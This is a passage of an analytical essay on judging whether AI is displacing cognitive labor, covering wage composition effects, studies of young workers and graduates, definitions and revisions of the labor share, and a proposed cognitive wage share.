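Metaculus also argues that AI is the main cause by comparing its forecast with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection of 3.1 percent job growth from 2024 to 2034, which it treats as a baseline with little or no AI. This comparison seems weaker because the forecast for a scenario in which AI stops improving is already 2.4 points below the bureau's projection, nearly half of the total 5.3-point gap. The spread of existing AI might explain that part of the gap, but so might lower immigration, which forecasters also mention.

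### How average pay rises when nobody gets a raise

Suppose a software team has five juniors who earn $60,000 and five seniors who earn $120,000, so the average salary is $90,000. AI learns to do the juniors' work, and the company lets four of them go. The average salary of the remaining six is $110,000, which is 22 percent higher even though nobody got a raise.

The median, which Metaculus uses, goes up even more, from $90,000 to $120,000, while the company's payroll falls from $900,000 to $660,000. If the company also cut the remaining workers' pay by 10 percent, the average would still be $99,000, higher than before the layoffs.

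Economists call this a composition effect, because the average changes with the mix of workers. Metaculus' forecasters account for it when they list the early automation of lower-paid roles as a reason to expect a higher median wage for financial specialists. For developers, they instead mention higher productivity, visa limits that keep out foreign competitors, and lower inflation.

The composition effect could still account for much of the forecast rise in developers' pay. If the lowest-paid tenth of developers left, the new median would be the old 55th percentile. If pay at that percentile was 5 percent above the old median, the departures would account for about half of the forecast 10 percent rise.

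Statisticians can remove the effect by following the same people over time or by holding the mix of juniors and seniors fixed. If each group always gets half the weight, the average in the example stays at $90,000. Fixed weights require data on experience or age, and OEWS collects neither.

Automation can also change how much the remaining work pays. In *Expertise* (2025), the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that the effect depends on which tasks machines take over. If machines take over the simple tasks, the remaining job requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify for it and their pay rises. If machines take over the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining job, so pay falls and employment can grow.

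AI could raise or lower translators' wages, depending on which tasks it takes over. If AI translates routine letters and leaves court documents to people, there will be fewer translators and they will earn more. If AI can handle the legal terminology and people only check names and dates, almost anyone who reads both languages could do the job, and there might be more translators than today, all earning less. In both cases, AI would have automated a large part of the work without making human translators obsolete.

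### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The firms together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into fifths by their exposure to AI.

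Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employment across all ages grew by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth.

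Almost half of that 19 percent gap comes from growth in young people's employment in the less exposed jobs. If that employment had stayed flat, the gap would be 11 percent. Growth in jobs for young nurses, for example, would widen the gap even if employment among young developers didn't change.

Firms mostly reduced the number of young people they employ by hiring fewer of them, and the change hasn't shown up in base pay. Layoff data could therefore miss some of AI's effects. For example, *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows AI-related job loss through unemployment insurance claims. Graduates who have never been hired usually can't make a claim, because the insurance is for people who have lost a job.

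Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they adjust for remote work and for how strongly higher interest rates affect each occupation. It also kept growing long after interest rates peaked. Interest rates don't easily explain why the declines are largest in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it as an assistant.

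They also acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence and call their results early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. It also shrinks when they adjust for the education each occupation requires, which could mean that the real problem is a weak market for graduates. But if AI mainly affects jobs that require a degree, the adjustment would remove part of AI's effect.

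### Why other data show less

According to Karger and colleagues, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found similar declines among young workers in Denmark, but the declines were not strongly linked to whether firms had adopted generative AI. If AI were the cause, we might expect the firms that use it to have cut back the most on young workers.

This is weaker evidence against AI as the cause than it looks. Suppose one translation agency adopts AI and halves its prices. A rival that doesn't use AI loses half its clients and stops hiring. A comparison of the two would show the drop in hiring at the agency without AI, even though AI caused it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention that such effects make it difficult to compare adopters with non-adopters. Firms also choose whether to adopt AI, so adopters may have been growing faster to begin with.

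The Budget Lab at Yale found that, across the whole labor market, the mix of occupations by AI exposure had remained broadly stable. This is consistent with a large effect on a small group. If young people in exposed jobs are 3 percent of all workers, a 19 percent shortfall among them amounts to about 0.6 percent of the workforce. Occupations grow and shrink for many reasons, and Metaculus forecasters expect the mix to have changed by about 9 percent between November 2022 and 2027, so a shift of 0.6 percent would be very hard to detect.

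Karger and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Davis, who found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, while wages there hadn't fallen. Steady average wages could mean that firms value their workers as much as before, or that they have stopped hiring the lowest-paid ones. The software team in the example had higher average pay even though it had fewer jobs. Employers also tend to avoid cutting the pay of people they keep, so wages may respond long after hiring does.

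Edlich and Slok (2026) found the opposite pattern in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using data on what people do with Claude to decide which were exposed to AI. They found a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in the exposed occupations after 2023, and no effect on employment. Their method removes fixed differences between occupations and anything that affects all of them in the same year, but not a shock that affects only some of them. Service workers had the largest decline, 24.3 percent, and top earners had no significant decline. Pay in low-wage service jobs grew unusually fast after the pandemic, so a return to normal growth might look like an effect of AI.

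Edlich and Slok's finding of no employment effect is less surprising because they count everyone in an occupation, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found little difference at that level.

### Graduates and missing jobs

Two papers from September 2026 seem to conflict on recent college graduates. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to look at June, July and August 2026, when many graduates were looking for their first job. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't jump compared with earlier summers. It also didn't rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without a degree, two groups that a general slowdown would also affect. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included people who said they wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed,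 but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that employment soon after graduation fell by 5 percentage points among the most exposed graduates, and that their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. In a June draft, Tucker and Warren (2026) and a co-author measured each college major's exposure from the exposure of the occupations its recent graduates had entered.

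Both results could be right. If the most exposed graduates are a fifth of the total, a 5-point fall in their employment rate lowers the rate for all graduates by only one point, which a household survey could easily miss. The unemployment rate also doesn't reflect job quality, since a computer science graduate who works in a shop counts as employed.

That graduate also shows why it helps to follow people instead of occupations. OEWS counts her as a retail salesperson, so if she earns less than she would have as a developer, the loss doesn't affect the developer wages it reports. Grouping graduates by major links her lower pay to the occupation she couldn't enter.

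The largest estimate of jobs lost so far comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the two groups found the US would now have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. It has 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. More than half of the missing jobs are therefore ones that employers never created.

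The result depends on the old trend. The whole gap would disappear if white-collar employment had grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI. The two groups mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. They also have some evidence more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, entry-level jobs' share of postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the broader economy hardly changed.

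The main white-collar sectors kept expanding while they lost jobs, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026), so weak demand for what they sell probably doesn't explain the losses. Automation could have let them produce more with fewer people, but firms that overhired during the pandemic could also have cut staff without losing output.

### What wage data would have to show

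Wage statistics cover only people who are still paid for their work. If a translation agency drops its lowest-paid translators first, average pay can keep rising until none are left. A better indicator would be the pay employers offer each year to comparable workers, such as translators with five years' experience and a particular qualification.

For obsolescence to be the best explanation, what employers offer for human work would have to fall for experienced people as well as beginners, even while the economy was growing. Employers would also have to use fewer hours of human work without buying less of the product, since otherwise the cause might be lower demand for the product. If the price of equivalent AI work limits wages, pay should also fall as that price falls.

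| Explanation | Translation that clients buy | Hours of human work | Offer to an experienced translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | Falls | Fall | Falls, then recovers |
| Work moves abroad | Steady or rises | Fall at home, rise abroad | Falls at home |
| AI replaces beginners | Steady or rises | Fall | Steady or rises |
| AI helps translators do more | Rises | Steady or rise | Rises |
| Translators are becoming obsolete | Steady or rises | Fall toward zero everywhere | Falls until people leave |

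The ADP results look most like the third row, because employment in exposed jobs has fallen for young people but kept pace for experienced workers. But payroll records don't include how much work the firms' customers bought, so they can't rule out the first two rows.

Even the pattern in the last row would show only that one occupation was ending. Cognitive labor in general would be economically obsolete only if the same pattern appeared in most cognitive occupations, leaving people with no other cognitive work that paid what they used to earn.

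No public series combines these figures. OEWS covers jobs and wages but omits ages, freelancers and output. ADP has workers' ages and pay but not their employers' spending on AI. AI companies know what their customers spend on AI but not what those customers pay their staff. Such a series would track fixed pieces of work, such as translating a 5,000-word contract to a standard clients accept, and record the human hours, a comparable worker's pay and the cost of the AI.

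Suppose such a series showed that the contract took eight hours of human work at $40 an hour in 2025, and half an hour of checking at $45 an hour in 2035. The hourly wage would have risen 12.5 percent, while the amount clients paid people for each contract would have fallen from $320 to $22.50. To know whether translators as a group earned less, we would also need the number of contracts clients ordered. If clients ordered 15 times as many, translators would earn slightly more in total than in 2025.

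## The labor share of income as a resolution source

Unlike wages in one occupation, the labor share measures how a whole economy divides its income between workers and the owners of capital. In Restrepo's model the share eventually approaches zero, but forecasters on a Metaculus question expect it to fall only from about 62 percent to 57.8 percent in 2030 and 55.7 percent in 2035. Several statistics are called the "labor share", though, and on some of them the US figure is already lower than both forecasts.

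### What the question asks

Metaculus' question *What will the labor share of national income (%) be* has "national income" in its title but "gross domestic income" in its web address. National income is what a country's residents earn from production after subtracting depreciation, the value that buildings, machines and software lose each year. Gross domestic income is a larger total that includes depreciation.

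Suppose employees receive $51 of every $100 of gross income, and depreciation accounts for $17. The employees' share is 51 percent of gross income, but 61 percent of the $83 left after depreciation. When Metaculus launched its labor forecasts, it gave a starting value of 62.1 percent, which fits labor's share of national income but is much too high for its share of gross domestic income.

These were Metaculus' combined forecasts on December 5, 2026:

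| Year | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 53.4% | 57.8% | 60.7% | 37 |
| 2035 | 51.0% | 55.7% | 60.3% | 50 |

The median forecast falls by about four points before 2030 but only two in the next five years, which is odd if forecasters expect AI to become more disruptive over time. They also see a one-in-four chance that the share will be below 53.4 percent in 2030, a drop of almost nine points in a few years. Perhaps some of them started from a different statistic that was already close to 53 or 50 percent. That would lower the 2030 forecast and make the later decline smaller.

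Even if the 2035 median forecast came true, workers' pay could still rise. The same forecasters expect output per hour to grow by 27.5 percent between 2025 and 2035. If income per hour grew as much and the labor share fell from 62.1 to 55.7 percent, average hourly pay would rise by about 14 percent (1.275 × 55.7/62.1 ≈ 1.14). The forecasters expect the median hourly wage to rise by only 3 percent. Both figures could be right if the highest earners received most of the gain, or if the prices workers pay rose faster than the prices of what they produce.

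### One name, several statistics

Journalists usually quote the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure. It is the labor compensation paid in a sector divided by the sector's output in current dollars, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*. The nonfarm business sector also excludes government and accounts for about three-fourths of gross domestic product (GDP), according to Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share*.

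*U.S workers just took home their smallest share of capital since 1947* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in January 2026 that the labor share had hit a record low of 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The share was lower still in the second quarter of 2026, at 52.8 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

Employees' share of gross domestic income is even lower. *Labor share of income hits record low as corporate profits soar* (Damon, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal calculation of 51 percent for the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter it had fallen to 49.6 percent, according to *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, a 2026 article in the Main Street Independent.

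News reports often mix up these figures. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) describes the bureau's 52.8 percent as a share of GDP, while *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) calls it a share of national income. The headline of *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) does the same, although the chart below it is labeled correctly. *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (Common Dreams, 2026) puts a GDP label on what appears to be the share of gross domestic income.

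Mislabeling the labor share can cause an error larger than the trend being forecast. Someone who resolved the Metaculus question using a headline about "national income" could be off by about nine points, while forecasters expect a total decline of about six by 2035. If the question used the bureau's series, the median forecast for 2030 would imply that workers' share was about to rise by five points.

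Manifold's *Will labor’s share of income decline in 2025?* avoids this problem. It specifies the nonfarm business series on FRED, a Federal Reserve database, and compares the first quarter of 2025 with the fourth. Another Metaculus question, *Will the labor share of US GDP be at least 40%* in 2029, uses a different total, so even questions on the same platform aren't directly comparable.

### Taking out indirect taxes

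In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken finds no decline in labor's share since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He starts with the income of private nonfarm businesses and subtracts indirect taxes, such as sales taxes and customs duties. Businesses collect these taxes through their prices and pass them to the government, so neither workers nor owners receive the money.

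Suppose workers receive 54 out of a total income of 100, of which 8 is indirect tax. Their uncorrected labor share is 54 percent, and their share of income excluding the tax is 54/92, or 58.7 percent. If the government then collects one more unit of customs duty and businesses raise their prices to cover it, total income rises to 101. The uncorrected share falls by half a point to 53.5 percent, even though no worker has lost pay or been replaced by a machine. The share excluding indirect tax is still 58.7 percent.

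If businesses paid the extra duty out of their profits instead, the total would stay at 100. The uncorrected share would remain 54 percent, and the corrected one would rise to 54/91, or 59.3 percent. Taxes can therefore still change the corrected share, but it measures the relevant quantity, which is how workers and owners divide the money they receive.

National income, as US statisticians define it, also includes indirect taxes. Higher customs duties could therefore lower the share in the Metaculus question too.

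Prakken's result is a useful warning, but taxes may not explain all of it. His corrected share fell from 69 percent in 2000 to 61 percent in 2022, and Crosby gives the bureau's figure for early 2000 as 63.9 percent. If taxes were the only difference, they were about 7 percent of the sector's income in 2000. If the corrected share was still 61 percent in early 2026, when the bureau reported 53.7 percent, taxes would have been 12 percent. Customs duties alone seem too small to explain that increase, so the two series probably differ in some other way. His data also end in the first quarter of 2026, just before the bureau's share fell by almost another point.

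### Must AI lower the labor share?

Prakken calls a falling labor share the "surefire marker" that businesses have adopted AI agents. His argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly businesses switch from workers to machines when machines become cheaper. If the price of machines relative to wages falls to 1/*h* of its old level, the ratio of capital income to labor income changes by a factor of

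*h*^(σ − 1)

where σ is the elasticity. Take an economy in which workers receive 60 and capital 40, and machines become half as expensive, so *h* is 2.

- If σ is 1, businesses use twice as many machines per worker at half the price. Spending on machines keeps pace with wages, and the labor share stays at 60 percent.
- If σ is 2, they use four times as many. Capital receives 80 for every 60 that goes to workers, and the labor share falls to 43 percent.
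- If σ is 0.5, they use only 1.4 times as many, and the labor share rises to 68 percent.

Economists long assumed that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) was about 1, because the labor share had been fairly constant. Prakken expects AI agents to raise σ, since they are close substitutes for some workers and are rapidly getting cheaper.

This is plausible, but it doesn't make the marker fully reliable. AI that mostly helps people do more could spread through the whole economy without lowering the labor share. Prakken himself suggests that a single figure for all businesses could hide early effects in the most vulnerable sectors.

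### Other choices that move the number

**Self-employment.** A freelance translator's income is partly pay for her time and partly a return on her computer, software and client list. Money and Banking notes that this mixture makes labor income hard to measure and that self-employed people tend to underreport their income. The shares of national and gross domestic income described here count only employees' compensation. If an agency fires a translator and then pays her the same amount as a freelancer, those shares fall even though she does the same work. The bureau instead assumes that self-employed people earn as much per hour for their labor as employees do. If employees earn $30 an hour and a freelancer makes $90,000 in 2,000 hours, $60,000 counts as labor income and $30,000 as capital income.

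Self-employment also complicates comparisons with the past. FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income* gives employees' share as 49.5 percent in 1929, about the same as in late 2026. But far more Americans ran their own farms and shops in 1929, and their earnings didn't count as employee compensation, so a similar share today may have a different cause.

Shares that a company gives its employees generally count as wages when the employees gain full ownership. If an engineer is promised shares worth $50,000 and they are worth $200,000 by the time she owns them, the whole $200,000 counts as labor income, including the $150,000 increase in the share price. A boom in AI stocks could therefore support the labor share for a while by raising the pay of people who build AI.

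**Depreciation.** AI servers lose their value much faster than office buildings. In the earlier example, employees received $51 of $100 in gross income, and $17 of that $100 was depreciation. If new data centers add $5 of depreciation and $5 of gross income, labor's share of gross income falls from 51 to 48.6 percent, while its share of national income, which excludes depreciation, stays at 61 percent. The Heritage Foundation's *Labor's Share of Income Little Changed Since 1948* argues that depreciation and the treatment of the self-employed explain the entire decline that the bureau had reported. That analysis, from a conservative think tank, predates the recent record lows, so it can't show that the same factors explain them.

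National income includes the rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their own homes. Hardly any of this rent goes to workers. If employees receive 62 of 100 units of national income and this rent adds 2 units to the total, their share falls to 60.8 percent. The bureau's series leaves out owner-occupied homes, so its labor share wouldn't fall.

### A record that changes after publication

Data revisions can reverse the answer to a question even when the question names the right series. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported the bureau's first estimate for the first quarter of 2026 as 54.1 percent. In June, Quartz (2026) reported a revised figure of 53.7 percent. A question asking whether the share would fall below 54 percent would have resolved "no" on the first estimate and "yes" on the second. Scheid (2026) was still using the first estimate at the end of June.

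Larger revisions can arrive much later. In March 2026, FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* data showed the labor share falling by 1.7 percent over 2025. By November, revisions had reduced that fall to 0.7 percent. (These are percentages of the share itself. In percentage points, the fall went from about 0.9 to 0.4.) The government also updates its income accounts every year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics said in January 2026 that the latest update had changed its output figures back to 2020 and some of its compensation figures back to 2018.

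A question about 2035 should therefore specify which release counts. The first estimate would resolve the question sooner, but a figure published two or three years later would probably be more accurate. The choice matters less if the threshold is 10 percent than if it is 55 percent, because no ordinary revision is large enough to move the labor share from near its present level to 10 percent.

### A decline that began long before ChatGPT

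The bureau's share averaged 63 percent from 1947 to 2000 and 57.2 percent from 2010 to early 2017, according to Money and Banking. That drop of about six points had already happened more than five years before ChatGPT was released. In Prakken's version, the share fell by eight points between 2000 and 2022. Language models can't have caused much of either decline.

Economists disagree about what lowered the US labor share. In Marketplace's *Workers used to earn about two-thirds of the income their labor generates* (2024), Erica Groshen, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, partly blames globalization. When a US company contracts work to people overseas, their pay isn't part of American workers' compensation.

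Offshoring can look much like automation in the labor share. Suppose a translation agency takes in $800,000 a year and pays its American translators $500,000. If it has no other costs, the labor share is 62.5 percent. It then lets half of them go and buys the same work from translators abroad for $150,000. The agency's contribution to US income is now $650,000, of which its remaining American translators receive $250,000, or 38 percent. The figures would be identical if it had spent the $150,000 on imported AI services, even though people still do all the translation when the work is offshored.

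Weaker unions could also explain part of the decline; GDN Online mentions them along with globalization and automation. Prakken attributes the decline to software beginning to replace workers during the dot-com era. If he is right, the decline was an early stage of a process that AI would continue.

The labor share may also have fallen because large, highly profitable companies have gained ground. If two firms have equal incomes, and one pays 70 percent of its income to workers while the other pays 30 percent, their combined labor share is 50 percent. If the second firm grows until it earns three-quarters of their combined income, the labor share falls to 40 percent, even if neither firm has changed how it does its work. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, quotes the economist Gregory Daco of EY-Parthenon, who thinks AI has so far mainly increased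 this kind of concentration. Daco attributes the recent productivity gains to a decade of older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. Scheid, by contrast, attributes rising productivity and a falling labor share partly to AI.

Rising prices account for much of the latest drop in the labor share, which equals the labor cost of one unit of output divided by the price of that unit. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, labor cost per unit rose by 1.4 percent while the labor share fell by 1.8 percent, so businesses' prices must have risen by a little over 3 percent. Tariffs and higher profit margins can raise prices without raising wages. So can expensive oil, which Roytburg mentions as a source of inflation that year.

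A fall to 55.7 percent by 2035 would therefore be weak evidence that AI had replaced workers. The evidence would be stronger if the share, after removing indirect taxes, fell most in the industries that had automated the most work, and if those industries weren't sending the work abroad. A fall to 5 percent would be much harder to explain without machines, since none of these other causes has ever produced a fall nearly that large.

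### Building a cognitive wage share

The labor share combines the pay of translators and roofers, so even a perfect measurement of it would not isolate cognitive labor. No official series separates cognitive from physical labor. The national accounts group pay by industry, which puts a hospital's surgeons, billing clerks and cleaners together. Employers' tax records show how much each person earned but generally not what work they did. Many people, such as nurses, also do both kinds of work in the same hour.

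The occupational wage survey that settles Metaculus' questions about jobs could provide an approximation:

Cognitive wage share = (*N*₁*w*₁*c*₁ + *N*₂*w*₂*c*₂ + … + *N*ₙ*w*ₙ*c*ₙ) / national income

For each occupation, *N* is the number of employees, *w* is their mean annual wage, and *c* is the fraction of their pay that we attribute to cognitive work. The wage has to be the mean because multiplying the median by the number of employees doesn't give total pay. The O\*NET task lists could help set *c*.

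Here is an invented economy with a national income of $70 million:

| Occupation | Workers | Average wage | Total wages | Cognitive fraction | Cognitive wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 100 | $130,000 | $13.0m | 1 | $13.0m |
| Translators | 50 | $60,000 | $3.0m | 1 | $3.0m |
| Nurses | 200 | $90,000 | $18.0m | 0.5 | $9.0m |
| Roofers | 150 | $50,000 | $7.5m | 0 | $0 |
| Total | 500 | | $41.5m | | $25.0m |

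The labor share is 59 percent and the cognitive wage share is 36 percent. Suppose machines take over all the programming and translation, and the 150 people who did that work become roofers at $50,000 each. If national income stays the same, the labor share falls to 47 percent, a decline that outsourcing or concentration could also explain. The cognitive wage share falls to 13 percent, all of it earned by the nurses.

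The result depends heavily on *c*. The original cognitive share would be 23 percent if we treated nursing as entirely physical and 49 percent if we treated it as entirely cognitive. Any value of *c* is defensible as long as it stays fixed, for the same reason that a list of tasks needs weights from a base year.

### Pay the wage bill would miss or misread

The survey covers wages but not benefits such as health insurance and pensions, which have been around 12 percent of national income in recent decades. FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income* puts them at only 0.9 percent in 1929. Adding the same percentage to everyone's wages would overstate a lawyer's benefits and understate a clerk's, because health insurance costs an employer about the same for both. The survey also leaves out stock bonuses, which could make a large difference for software developers.

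Owners' pay is harder to measure. An architect who owns her firm might pay herself a salary of $80,000 and take another $120,000 as profit. The survey would record at most the $80,000. If AI then let her replace ten employees, her profit might rise to $600,000, partly as a reward for her judgment and partly as a return on owning the firm. We could estimate the value of her labor by what she would have to pay someone else to run the firm. If a capable manager would cost $150,000, that is a reasonable value for her work, and the rest is income from capital. But nobody collects this information for millions of small firms. And if AI could manage the firm for $1,000 a year, her labor might be worth close to nothing while her income was higher than ever.

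The wage bill would also include pay for holding a license or filling a role the law requires. Suppose machines translate court documents, but the law requires a certified translator to sign each one. If she earns $100,000 a year for signing, the formula would count all of it as pay for cognitive work, even if she never read a page. Company officers and notaries could be in the same position.

Comparing places with different laws would give better evidence than excluding every licensed occupation, since patients pay surgeons for much more than their licenses. If one state stopped requiring a certified translator's signature and certified translators' pay there fell to almost nothing, while it stayed at $100,000 in a neighboring state that still required it, we could conclude that clients had been paying for the signature and not for the translator's work.
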